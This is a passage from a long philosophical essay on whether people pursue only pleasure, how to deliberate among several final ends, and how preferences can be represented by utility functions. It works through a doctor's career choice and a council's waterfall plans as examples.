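An egoist can suggest another reward, that empathic people help because they look forward to sharing the victim's joy when she recovers. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments that tested this. In one, some participants knew they would hear whether their help had worked and others knew they would not. In the other two, participants could choose to hear news of a person in need, after learning that she had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of having improved. If empathic people want to share her joy, they should help more when they expect to hear the result, and want the news more when it is likely to be good. Neither the helping nor the requests for news followed this pattern. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, concluded from the tests done by then that empathy produces an altruistic motive, which exists alongside the egoistic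 ones.

Sober and Wilson accepted that the experiments had refuted several egoistic explanations, but not that they had refuted hedonism. A student who feels sorry for Elaine may expect the memory of her to be troubling even after leaving the experiment. Leaving would not prevent that pain, and helping may be the easiest way to avoid it. Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this explanation in *Altruism or psychological escape* (2009) by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget the person in need. Participants who felt empathy still tended to help. This makes the explanation from memory less likely, but a hedonist can still propose a reward or relief that nobody has yet tested.

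Sober and Wilson therefore turned to evolution. A hedonistic parent who learns that her child is in danger has to feel distress and then believe that helping the child is the best way to end it. A parent who also wants the child to be safe for its own sake can act without those steps. Since natural selection favours reliable care, they argued, it probably gave parents both motives. One could object that if a hedonist can explain any helpful act, a hedonistic parent could be just as reliable, and selection would not favour the other design. I think this objection is overstated.

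A hedonist can explain each act afterwards, but a mechanism built on distress might still fail at times, for instance in a parent too tired to feel much. However, the argument is about what evolution was likely to produce, and nobody has observed the two kinds of parent.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick separates pleasure from its usual causes by imagining a machine that can give a person any experiences she likes. She would believe that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick expected most people to refuse to be connected, and inferred that they care about doing certain things and being a certain kind of person, as well as about how their lives feel from the inside.

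If someone expects far more pleasure in the machine and still refuses, she is not pursuing the greatest pleasure she can foresee. But it is hard to know why she refuses. She may suspect that the machine will break down, find the idea of the tank disgusting, or just prefer the life she is used to.

Felipe De Brigard tested the last possibility in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and to choose between staying connected and returning to reality. Of those told that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. The share was 46% among those told only that their real lives were very different, and 50% among those told that they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

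These answers weaken Nozick's conclusion, because most people should have left the machine in each case if they cared about reality above all. They give hedonism less support, since half the students turned down what sounds like a very pleasant life in Monaco, apparently because it was not the life they knew, and attachment to a familiar life is not the pursuit of the greatest pleasure. A hedonist could say that the students expected the change to be painful, but De Brigard's figures do not show whether they did.

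Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), found that 84% of his participants rejected the machine in a scenario close to Nozick's. When he asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life connected, participants were much more evenly split. Attachment to the familiar and fear of the machine therefore probably explain a good part of the refusals, though many people favoured reality even for the stranger.

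### Choosing against one's own forecast

Few people will ever face a choice like Nozick's. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people about more ordinary choices. The respondents were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One scenario offered a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, or a job paying $140,000 that allowed six. The economists asked respondents which job they would choose, and which would give them a happier life or leave them more satisfied with it.

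On average, the two answers agreed 83% of the time, and most of the disagreements were in the same direction. In the choice between sleep and income, 12% of the Denver patients expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, while only 1% did the reverse. Among the Cornell students, the figures were 23% and 1%. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. The gap was widest when students chose between following their interests and a more practical career. Leaving aside those who expected no difference in happiness, 35% thought they would be happier following their interests but would choose the career. As a check, the economists offered a choice between an apple and an orange, where only 5% of answers conflicted.

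Carelessness does not explain this well, since random mistakes would not favour one side so consistently. Asking the same people both questions may have led some to exaggerate the difference. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. Only 7% of the students said any conflict between their own answers would have been a mistake. Many said they were thinking of their family's happiness, or of long-term goals such as success in a career.

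Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, the other eleven aspects alone accounted for 21%, and all twelve together accounted for 41%. Sense of purpose mattered most after happiness, followed by control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status.

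Butler's point also weakens the support that hedonism gets from the 83% and from the finding that expected happiness predicted choices better than anything else. Someone who wants a career for its own sake will usually expect to be happy if she gets it and disappointed if she does not, so her two answers will agree even though happiness is not her aim. The cases of disagreement are more informative, because in them people say they would choose the option they expect to make them less happy.

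These choices were all hypothetical, but the same four economists later studied a real one in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked hospital training posts for the national matching system, which uses the rankings to assign the posts. The students' rankings implied different trade-offs between features of the posts, such as prestige, than their predictions of their own well-being did. So people seem to depart from their forecasts of well-being in real choices too.

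### What a hedonist can still maintain

The surveys are strong evidence against the view that people always choose what they consciously expect to make them happiest. They are weaker evidence against the views that pleasure is usually the aim, or that people pursue it without realising. If people pursue pleasure without realising, a student who says she would sacrifice happiness for a career is mistaken about her motive, and is really after the pleasure of thinking well of herself. Surveys and thought experiments cannot test this view, because both rely on what people say they expect.

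A hedonist needs more than an explanation for every case, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between wrestling training that he thinks will damage his knees and staying home with a plate of linguine. Whichever he chooses, a hedonist can name a pleasure he was seeking. Used this way, the theory is as empty as Mises's claim about satisfaction. But if the hedonist specifies the pleasure in advance, as the shared-joy explanation did, experimenters can test the explanation, and Batson's group found evidence against several of this kind.

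The entry, which cites work as recent as 2025, treats the question as still open and describes a more limited theory that draws on psychology and neuroscience. In this theory, Williams proposes that the brain has two motivational pathways. One works by pleasure and pain, as hedonists believe, and the other by reflection, which hedonism does not cover. If Williams is right, the colleague who finds cities boring and the doctor who stays out of duty may both be describing their motives correctly.

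## Deliberating with several final ends

A person who wants several things for their own sake has to choose when she cannot have them all. Philosophers disagree about whether she can choose rationally without some further end that the others serve. Much of the debate goes back to Aristotle, who argued in the fourth century BC that human action has a highest good.

### Aristotle's argument for a highest good

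Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* with activities that serve other activities. Craftsmen make bridles for riders, and cavalrymen ride so that their general can win. He argues that people cannot choose everything for the sake of something else, because the series would never end and desire would be "empty and vain". If we want some end for its own sake, and everything else for the sake of that end, it must be the chief good. Aristotle thought that knowing this end would help us live well, as a target helps archers.

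Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), accepted that some chains of reasons must exist if people act intentionally at all, but she criticised the step to a single final end. Even if every chain of reasons stops somewhere, there need not be one place where all of them stop. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, gives a parallel: every father has a child, but no child belongs to all fathers. If P(x, y) means that people pursue x for the sake of y, the faulty inference goes from

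∀x ∃y P(x, y): for every x, there is some y for the sake of which people pursue it

to

∃y ∀x P(x, y): there is some y for the sake of which people pursue every x.

In the first line, y can be a different end for each x, but in the second it has to be the same end for every x. The doctor prescribes drugs so that her patients will be well, and pays her mortgage so that her children will have a home. These two chains stop at different final ends.

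Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle made this mistake, partly because his sentence begins with "if". Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, takes him to be saying only that a single end would matter a great deal if there were one. On that reading, it is unclear why Aristotle mentions the endless series. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, answers that the sentence has two conditions and needs both. Suppose there is an end for the sake of which people pursue every end, and at least one end they do not pursue for the sake of any other. People pursue every other end for the sake of the first, so only the first can meet the second condition. There is therefore exactly one end of each kind, and they are the same end.

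This argument is valid, but it assumes that all ends lead to one. Vranas also finds a smaller mistake in the remark about the endless series. A man might work to earn money, earn money to eat, and eat to be strong enough to work. He chooses each thing for the sake of something else, but the series is circular, not infinite. The claim that an endless series would make desire empty is also not obvious. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, concedes that it appears false and defends it only as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology.

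The conference paper *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* offers another reading, on which Aristotle was describing one branching tree of activities with its own highest end and left open whether there were other trees. On that reading he commits no fallacy, but a person may have several highest goods.

Aristotle offered some support for the idea that all ends lead to one. He argued that politics directs the other arts, so its end includes theirs. Hardie objects that two arts can serve each other. Riders use bridles, for instance, and bridle makers may ride to work.

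### Happiness as one activity or as a whole life

Aristotle called the highest good *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness". He wrote that people choose honour, pleasure, understanding and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. This is consistent, since people can want a thing both as an end and as a means, but it leaves open how happiness relates to the other ends.

Hardie distinguished a dominant end, which is one object that a person wants above everything else, from an inclusive end, which is the orderly achievement of many things that she wants for their own sake. He thought that Aristotle confused the two, but explicitly treated philosophical contemplation as the dominant end. Hardie considered this a mistake, because even philosophy is not worth losing everything else for. He also thought that very few people live for one thing, and suggested Disraeli, with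 his political ambition, and Henry James, with his devotion to the novel, as possible examples of people who did.

Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, attributed the inclusive view to Aristotle himself. On Ackrill's reading, happiness is "a life, not the reward of a life", and the activities that make it up are ends in themselves. His disagreement with Hardie is partly about Aristotle's statement that the human good is activity in accordance with virtue and, if there are several virtues, with the "best and most complete". Hardie took the most complete virtue to be theoretical wisdom. Ackrill took it to mean all the virtues together, and cited a passage in the *Eudemian Ethics* where Aristotle treats a single virtue as part of a whole.

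If the doctor had a dominant end, she could ask which option served it best. If she has an inclusive end, a life that includes both her patients and her children, she cannot decide by asking which option contains more happiness, because she first has to work out what place each should have in that life. An inclusive end therefore gives her a reason to plan, but no measure for comparing the parts of the plan.

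### The case for a common standard

Without such a measure, her choice can look arbitrary. If she says that her patients matter more than the salary, someone might ask in what respect they matter more. If she can't answer, her choice seems hard to distinguish from tossing a coin and standing by the result.

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates proposes to settle such choices by measurement. He points out that pleasures and pains, like visible objects, seem larger when they are close. A man drinks too much tonight because tomorrow's headache seems small from a distance. An art of measuring would correct his judgement, as a ruler corrects the eye. This works only if the options differ solely in how much of one thing they contain, which in this part of the dialogue is pleasure. Scholars dispute whether Plato himself held this view.

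Martha Nussbaum argues in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986) that Socrates adopts pleasure as the standard because a science of choice needs one, not because he has found that people value nothing else. She thinks such a science would also change what people want. Someone who sees two piles of identical coins has no reason to be tempted by the smaller. If people saw all goods this way, they would no longer knowingly choose the worse option, but they would also have no reason to care about a particular person when another could provide the same amount of value. The doctor would come to see her oldest patients as replaceable sources of value. Her choice would be easier partly because she would lose the view of them that makes it hard now.

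Sidgwick made a less radical case for a standard. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he found ordinary moral rules, such as keeping promises and repaying kindness, too vague to settle conflicts between them. He argued that people need a common end to decide such cases, and that the best candidate was happiness, by which he meant pleasure.

But Sidgwick also found that agreeing on what to measure does not settle whose happiness to count. It seemed reasonable to him for a person to seek her own greatest happiness over her whole life, and equally reasonable for her to treat another person's happiness as no less important than her own. Suppose staying would reduce the doctor's happiness by 10 units and increase her patients' by 30. On the first principle she should leave, and on the second she should stay. Even if these figures are exact and everyone accepts them, she cannot use them to decide which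 principle to follow.

Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason. The two principles would always agree if God or some moral order rewarded people for their sacrifices, but he did not think ethics alone could show that this happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty for the view that a rational person satisfies her desires over time. If she must consider the desires she will have in ten years, it is unclear why she may ignore those that other people have today. Sidgwick saw that someone could also question prudence by asking why she should sacrifice anything now for her later self.

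His conclusion weakens the case for a common standard without refuting it. Measurement would settle many choices that now seem arbitrary, but not the conflict between self-interest and benevolence, which is close to the doctor's. Even a hedonist therefore needs an account of how to reason when calculation has not settled a choice.

### Reasoning about the ends themselves

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends. He compared deliberation to a geometer working backwards from the figure he wants to construct. Aurel Kolnai took the opposite view in "Deliberation is of Ends" (1962). Choosing a means usually affects other things a person wants, so she has to consider whether the end is worth it. Someone who asks whether to drive all night to a friend's wedding is also asking how much the wedding matters compared with her safety.

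Hardie found the same kind of reasoning in Aristotle's examples. Aristotle mentions Alcmaeon, who killed his mother on his father's instructions rather than face death, as someone who plainly misjudged which acts are worth doing to avoid which harms. Looking for an efficient means would not have shown Alcmaeon his mistake. He needed to decide which things he would not do whatever the consequences, and Hardie regarded such decisions as part of forming an inclusive end.

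On Kolnai's account, the doctor chooses by comparing how far pursuing each end would set back her others. Her choice is rational to the extent that she has seen those setbacks and still thinks the end worth them. The account explains what she is deliberating about but gives her no rule for the comparison, so she may see every setback clearly and remain undecided.

David Wiggins, in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975), began with the Greek phrase that translators of Aristotle render as "means". It is closer to "what is towards the end", and it covers the parts of an end as well as the steps that lead to it. A daughter who wants to give her father a good seventieth birthday has to decide what would count as a good birthday for him before she can look for the best means. When she decides on a quiet lunch with two old friends, she has found out what her end requires in this case.

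For Wiggins, such a decision is rational if the person has noticed the relevant features of the situation and responded to the important ones. The daughter might remember, for example, that her father no longer hears well in a crowd. Wiggins does not think any general theory could replace this judgement. Two attentive people may therefore find different features decisive, and he has no formula to show which is right.

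### Making ends specific until they fit

Henry Richardson tried to give this kind of reasoning more structure. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), he argued that people can rationally specify even the ends they value solely for their own sake. To avoid specifying them arbitrarily, he argued, a person should choose the specification that best fits all her other ends, and should rely on a trained perception of her situation to remind her what those ends are.

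The doctor might begin with three ends: to look after her patients, to provide for her children, and to get some rest. Stated so generally, these ends conflict over the clinic's offer. She then asks what she cares about in each. Looking after her patients could mean treating them all herself, but when she thinks about why it matters, she decides she owes them a doctor they can call on any day. Providing for her children could mean earning as much as possible, but she decides it means keeping their home and paying for their education.

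She now judges the options by these more specific ends. Suppose her present income is enough for the mortgage and the children's education, and nobody else would cover the practice.

| | A doctor for the patients every day | Home and education secure | Unbroken nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compromise | No | Yes | Some |
| Leave | No | Yes | Yes |

The conflict between her patients and her children has disappeared, and she did not have to decide how much money a patient is worth. Rest still conflicts with the patients' need for a doctor. She might specify rest too, as enough sleep to work safely and enjoy her children's company, and then check whether she gets that much now. If she does, staying fits all three ends. Otherwise, she has to revise something again or accept losing something she values.

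She also has to avoid choosing a specification merely because it supports what she already wants to do. She can ask whether she would have described her duty to her patients the same way before the clinic made its offer, and whether she would apply that description to a colleague. If accepting it would mean changing her view of every other doctor who has moved, it fits badly with her other beliefs.

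One objection is that she has really been weighing her ends, and that "specifying" them just means giving less weight to money and sleep. This is partly true, since she could have chosen specifications that favoured leaving. But she did not apply weights she already had before deliberating. She can explain each revision by what the end is for, and others can criticise her explanation, whereas they could say little in reply if she reported only that one end felt more important.

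The more serious difficulty is that more than one set of specifications may fit. If the doctor could find a successor, she might decide that she owes her patients a good doctor, who need not be her. Leaving would then fit her ends too, perhaps better, because she could also sleep. Testing for fit rules out many careless answers, but it gives her no way to choose between two sets of ends that are equally coherent and equally acceptable to her on reflection.

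### Unity through principles

A defender of a single end might reply that someone with several ends is hardly one agent, since a different part of her wins each time. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that principles unify an agent. If the doctor's strongest desire simply moved her, something would have happened inside her, but she would not have acted as a whole person. To act, she has to decide which desires to treat as reasons. Korsgaard borrows Plato's comparison with a city, whose citizens want different things but can act together because they have a constitution.

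Her two main principles come from Immanuel Kant. The hypothetical imperative requires people to take the means to their ends, and the categorical imperative requires them to act only on a policy that they could will as a law for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such principles are "constitutive" on this view because willing anything at all commits a person to them.

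The doctor would first state her act and her reason together. She might consider leaving patients who depend on her, without arranging a replacement, to earn more. If she could not will that everyone with such responsibilities do the same for the same reason, she must reject the plan. But she could probably will that doctors stay in such towns, and also that they leave once they have found a good successor. When several plans pass the test, the principles do not rank them. Korsgaard also says that people's practical identities, such as doctor or mother, give them reasons, but the conflict here is partly between these identities.

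David Enoch objected in 2006 that a person might not care about being an agent in Korsgaard's sense, and might be content to be something similar without an agent's commitments. Others have doubted that unity requires morality, because a gangster can follow a strict code for decades. Korsgaard needs to answer these objections to derive morality from agency. But they don't undermine her narrower point that a person can be unified without having one goal that all his actions serve, since the gangster too is unified by a code and need not have such a goal.

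### Projects without an exact finishing point

The methods so far concern a single decision, but most ends take months or years to pursue. Sergio Tenenbaum argues in *Acting and satisficing* (2015) that looking for the best option at every moment often makes no sense for such ends. "Satisficing" means choosing something good enough even when something better may be available.

Its defenders often give the example of a woman who accepts $150,000 for her house although she expects that she could get more by waiting. The case does not prove much, because she may also want to avoid months of worry, and accepting may be the best decision once she counts everything she wants. If a buyer offered her $150,000 and $160,000 at the same time, she would be foolish to take the lower sum.

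Tenenbaum therefore uses a different case, in which Mary wants to run a marathon and also likes to sing. At any moment she would rather sing for one more second than start her training run, and one second makes no noticeable difference to her fitness. But if she reasons like this every time, she will never be ready for the marathon, and she would rather run it than have any amount of extra singing. The whole series of choices is irrational, although none of them need be irrational by itself.

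Tenenbaum concludes that she has to judge her conduct from two perspectives. At any given moment, she may do what she most prefers, or she may train instead. Over the whole period, she must choose training often enough to be ready for the race, but not every time, because then she would never sing. He suggests that she revise her two ends to "enough singing given that I am also training" and "enough training given that I am also a singer". She succeeds if she achieves both, and no exact amount of either is optimal.

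A defender of maximising could reply that Mary should choose the best weekly schedule and ignore single seconds. This is sensible advice, but no schedule would be exactly best, since she could add a second of singing to any of them without noticing a difference in her running. Her preferences also create a problem for Tenenbaum. He acknowledges that they are not transitive, and many decision theorists would see that as a fault in Mary rather than in the theory of maximising.

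Tenenbaum also denies that having two ends commits a person to a precise ranking of every combination of them. The end of building a house gives a builder some reason to prefer bricks to papier mâché, but no similar standard ranks an hour of singing against an hour of training. A theorist could construct a ranking by asking Mary thousands of questions about which combinations she would choose, but Tenenbaum doubts that her replies would track anything significant. He also does not think that instrumental reason requires her to follow the stronger desire. She can give one end priority, but this is a further end, which she may or may not have.

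If the doctor stays, she will face Mary's problem almost every week. Missing one dinner with her children to see a patient will not harm them, but missing nearly every dinner might. On Tenenbaum's account, she acts rationally if she is at home often enough and sees her patients often enough, even though she cannot say exactly how many dinners that requires. His account helps her less with the clinic's offer. On his view, when two ends conflict, instrumental reason requires only that she revise them until they are compatible, and she could do that by giving up part of either.

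## How several motives become one utility function

Decision theorists start from a person's ranking of options, however the person arrived at it, and prove that if the ranking meets certain conditions, numbers can represent it. Tenenbaum's doubt about ranking Mary's combinations of singing and training is therefore no obstacle for them. Her motives affect the numbers only through the ranking.

### From a ranking to numbers

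Suppose a district council owns the land around a waterfall and has four plans for it. The members agree that a small power plant would be best and a full dam worst. They consider the other two plans, leaving the waterfall untouched and leasing the site to a hotel, equally good. We can turn this ranking into utilities by giving each plan a number equal to how many of the four plans it is at least as good as, including itself. The plant gets 4, the waterfall and the hotel get 3 each, and the dam gets 1.

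Counting works for any finite set of options if the preferences are complete and transitive. Suppose the council prefers A to B. By transitivity, A is at least as good as every option that B is at least as good as. A's count also includes A itself, which B's count does not, so A's count is higher by at least one. If the council is indifferent between A and B, both are at least as good as the same options, so their counts are equal. Completeness rules out any other case.

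Without these conditions, counting gives wrong answers. If the council preferred the plant to the waterfall, the waterfall to the dam and the dam to the plant, each would be at least as good as itself and one other, so all three would get 2, as if the council were indifferent between them. If the council could not compare the hotel with anything, the hotel would get 1 and the plant 3, although nobody on the council thinks the plant is better than the hotel.

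Counting also fails when there are infinitely many options. If the council could divert any share of the river, nearly every plan would be at least as good as infinitely many others. Theorists therefore add a third condition, continuity. If A is preferable to B, anything close enough to A must also be preferable to B, and A must be preferable to anything close enough to B. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over combinations of goods always have a utility function.

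The construction is easy to follow when more of each good is always better. Suppose the council rates water in the fall and electricity on scales from 0 to 10. It compares each combination with balanced ones, which contain equal amounts of both. A balanced combination of 0 and 0 is no better than the one in question, and 10 and 10 is no worse. Continuity rules out sudden jumps, so the council must find some balanced combination in between exactly as good. If it finds 9 units of water and 4 of electricity exactly as good as 6 units of each, the first combination has a utility of 6.

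### A ranking that no numbers fit

One councillor thinks any extra water in the waterfall, however little, outweighs any amount of electricity, so she considers electricity only when two plans leave the same amount of water. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because they rank options as a dictionary orders words. Hers are complete and transitive, but not continuous. She prefers any amount of water above 5 units with no electricity to exactly 5 units with 10 of electricity, but her preference reverses if both plans leave exactly 5 units.

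No utility function represents her ranking if water can vary continuously. If one did, then at each level of water it would give the plan with 10 units of electricity a higher number than the plan with none, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels of water could not overlap, because every plan with more water would have a higher number than every plan with less. Each gap would contain at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so every level of water would have its own fraction. That is impossible, because Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that a continuous line has more points than there are fractions.

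The proof depends on infinitely fine differences. If the engineers measure both goods only in whole units from 0 to 10, then

u = 11 × water + electricity

represents the councillor's ranking exactly, since 10 units of electricity never make up for one unit of water. An observer who saw only the formula might conclude that she would give up a unit of water for 11 of electricity. She would not, and nobody can offer her 11. Giving one good absolute priority is therefore compatible with having a utility function, at least when the first good comes in separate steps.

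### Adding risk

The numbers from counting do not show how the council should choose between gambles. The council ranks the waterfall between the plant and the dam, but we cannot tell from this whether it would prefer the waterfall for certain to a coin toss between the other two.

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when numbers can represent such choices too. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states their theorem for lotteries, which assign a probability to each of a finite set of outcomes. An outcome can be anything, including a whole course of events. Preferences among lotteries must be complete and transitive, and small changes in probability must not reverse them abruptly. They must also satisfy independence. If L, M and N are lotteries and p is a probability above zero, then

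L is at least as good as M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N.

Here pL + (1 − p)N means getting L with probability p and otherwise N. For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that the national government will take over the site and build the dam whatever the council decides. The council prefers the plant to the waterfall, so independence requires it to prefer a 70% chance of the plant to a 70% chance of the waterfall, with the dam otherwise in both cases. The subjects who chose in Allais's pattern broke this condition, because their preference changed when the shared part of the two options changed.

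If preferences meet all four conditions, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that

L is at least as good as M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M.

The theorem does not itself give anyone a reason to obey the conditions.

### Putting numbers on the waterfall

The council can find its own utilities by answering questions about gambles. Leaving the hotel aside, it gives its best option, the plant, a utility of 1 and its worst, the dam, a utility of 0. Then it imagines applying for permission to build the plant, knowing that the application might lead the ministry to order a dam instead. At a 90% chance of getting the plant, the council would apply. At 30%, it would keep the waterfall. It finds that it is indifferent at 60%, so

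u(waterfall) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Continuity guarantees that there is such a point. There would be none for a councillor who preferred the plant to the waterfall but refused to run any risk of a dam. The waterfall's utility would have to be at least as high as that of any gamble between the plant and the dam, even one with a 99.9% chance of the plant. Only a utility of 1 would be high enough, but that is the plant's utility, and the councillor prefers the plant.

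Once the council has settled on 0.6, it can work out choices it has never considered. Suppose one plan gives an even chance of the waterfall or the dam, and another gives a 35% chance of the plant and otherwise the dam. Since the council regards the waterfall as equal to a 60% chance of the plant, independence lets it replace one with the other. The first plan is then equivalent to a 30% chance of the plant and a 70% chance of the dam. The second plan is better because it gives a 35% chance of the plant rather than 30%.

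The starting points 1 and 0 were arbitrary. We can multiply all the utilities by the same positive number and add any constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, without changing any choice. Multiplying by 50 and adding 20 gives 70 for the plant, 50 for the waterfall and 20 for the dam. In Levine's statement of the theorem, no other changes are allowed. Squaring the original numbers would keep their order but lower the waterfall to 0.36, and the gamble that the council regards as equally good would then have a higher expected utility.

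These conversions preserve the ratios of differences. On either scale, the step from the dam to the waterfall is one and a half times the step from the waterfall to the plant. The zero point is arbitrary, so we can't say that the waterfall is worth 60% as much as the plant.

The council knew the probabilities in these gambles. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage extended the result to cases where the probabilities are not given. He derived both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences among acts.

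### Different motives behind the same 0.6

Two councils could both end up with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 even if one cared only about the district's income and the other also cared about the beauty of the valley. Each would give points to what it cares about, in proportion to the strength of its preference.

| | Small plant | Waterfall | Dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| First council: income | 5 | 3 | 0 |
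| Second council: income | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Second council: beauty | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Second council: total | 11 | 9 | 6 |

Dividing the first council's points by 5 gives 1, 0.6 and 0. Subtracting 6 from the second council's totals and then dividing by 5 gives the same numbers. The councils would therefore make the same choice between any gambles over these three outcomes. As with the two doctors, nobody could infer their motives from these numbers.

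The difference between the councils would matter if circumstances changed. The first council gave the waterfall 3 points because tourists come to see it. If they stopped coming, that council would no longer prefer the waterfall to the dam, but the second council, which had expected no income from tourists, would not change its ranking. An observer would have to know each council's motives to predict this.

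The 0.6 may also depend on how the council feels about risk. A third council might value the waterfall exactly halfway between the dam and the plant, but dislike gambling with the valley. It would refuse a 50% chance of the plant and accept only a chance of 60% or more. Its utility for the waterfall would also be 0.6, although 0.5 would better describe how much it valued the waterfall.

### A summary of choices or a cause of them

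Whether the correct utility for the third council is 0.6 or 0.5 depends on what utility measures. Formalists, in Buchak's sense, can say it is 0.6 because that number represents the council's choices. A psychological realist who takes utility to be strength of desire would have to say it is 0.5, and that the council does not maximise expected utility.

The realist view is closer to how the idea began. In 1738, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli considered a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player gets $1 if heads comes up on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the expected payment, and there are infinitely many endings, so the expected payment is infinite. Yet few people would pay much to play. Bernoulli argued that this is because each further dollar is worth less to someone who already has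 many. If the worth of a prize grows as its logarithm, and we ignore any money the player already has, the game is worth only as much as a guaranteed $2.

Bernoulli used utility to explain preferences, while von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utility from preferences. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, calls the first kind of theory "preference-generating" and the second "preference-reflecting". In a preference-reflecting theory, an economist who assigns the waterfall a utility of 0.6 because of what the council chose cannot then use that utility to explain the choice.

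Many economists accept this limit. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that people behave as if they computed and compared values, just as a skilled billiards player makes shots as if he knew the geometry. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, add that Bernoulli's own explanation fits badly, because the value of extra money would have to fall so quickly to account for how little people offer for his game that the same curve could not explain their other choices.

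A realist can reasonably reply that something must cause the regularity in people's choices, but that cause need not be a single quantity. The second council's choices are perfectly regular because its members agreed on how to trade income against beauty. Their total is just a convenient way to keep track of that agreement.

### Redescribing the outcomes

The theorem is only as informative as the rules for deciding when two outcomes are the same. In Maurice's case, an interpreter could remove an apparent circle in his preferences by splitting one option in two. Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that, without a limit on such splitting, the conditions on preferences would exclude nothing.

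The council's preferences ran in a circle, but an interpreter can remove the circle by splitting each of its three options according to the alternative, as in "the waterfall instead of the plant". This gives six outcomes, and the council's choices compare each of them with only one other. Transitivity only restricts comparisons that link three or more outcomes, so these choices can no longer violate it. The same method would make any other choices consistent with transitivity.

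Completeness still requires the council to have a preference between, say, having the waterfall instead of the plant and having the dam instead of the waterfall. But no choice could offer both outcomes, since each includes a different rejected alternative. Broome called such preferences non-practical. An observer who sees only the council's choices can assign these preferences however he likes.

Redescribing the outcomes can also make the Allais pattern consistent with maximising expected utility. Someone who turns down a certain million and wins nothing may regret it, so that "nothing, after refusing a million" is worse for her than plain "nothing". Suppose her utilities are 100 for $5 million, 90 for $1 million, 0 for nothing and −50 for nothing with regret. In the first of Allais's choices, the certain million has an expected utility of 90 and the gamble 89.6. In the second, where there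 is no certain million to regret, the chance of $1 million has an expected utility of 9.9 and the chance of $5 million has 10. She therefore maximises expected utility by taking the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

By Broome's rule, this defence works only if it is rational for her to mind the regret. Similarly, if a council had promised the villages electricity from a small plant, it might reasonably distinguish keeping the waterfall instead of the plant from keeping it instead of the dam. The fact that one of the votes took place on a Tuesday would hardly justify that distinction.

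Followers of David Hume, who hold that reason does not judge basic preferences, would reject Broome's limit. They could use Dreier's rule, under which a person's actual preferences determine which differences matter, but then they cannot criticise the council that cares about Tuesdays. Either way, the mathematics does not settle which differences matter, so someone has to decide that before the formal conditions can show that a choice was inconsistent.

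### Looking for value in the brain

If utility is a real mental quantity, neuroscientists might be able to find it. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) gives a common reason to expect them to succeed: internally consistent choice requires a single scale of value, so the nervous system should represent one. But the theorems prove only that a theorist can assign numbers to consistent choices. A diner could choose consistently without a scale, by memorising a list of dishes from best to worst and ordering the first one available. Only experiments can show whether people use a scale to choose.

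Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, recorded single neurons in this region, which is at the front of the brain just behind the eyes, while monkeys chose between goods. According to Washington University in St. Louis, monkeys in this line of research chose between juices in varying amounts, and the researchers inferred the juices' relative value from the choices. For example, if a monkey takes one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three of apple. Some neurons' activity followed the value of a juice on offer, and other neurons' activity followed the value of the juice the monkey chose, regardless of which juice was on the left.

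A second study, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2007), found neurons whose response to one juice did not depend on which other juice was available. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares them to a diner who values steak the same whether the alternative is salmon or lobster. Such neurons could help explain why choices are transitive, because someone who gives each dish a fixed value and always picks the one with the highest value cannot choose steak over salmon, salmon over lobster, and lobster over steak.

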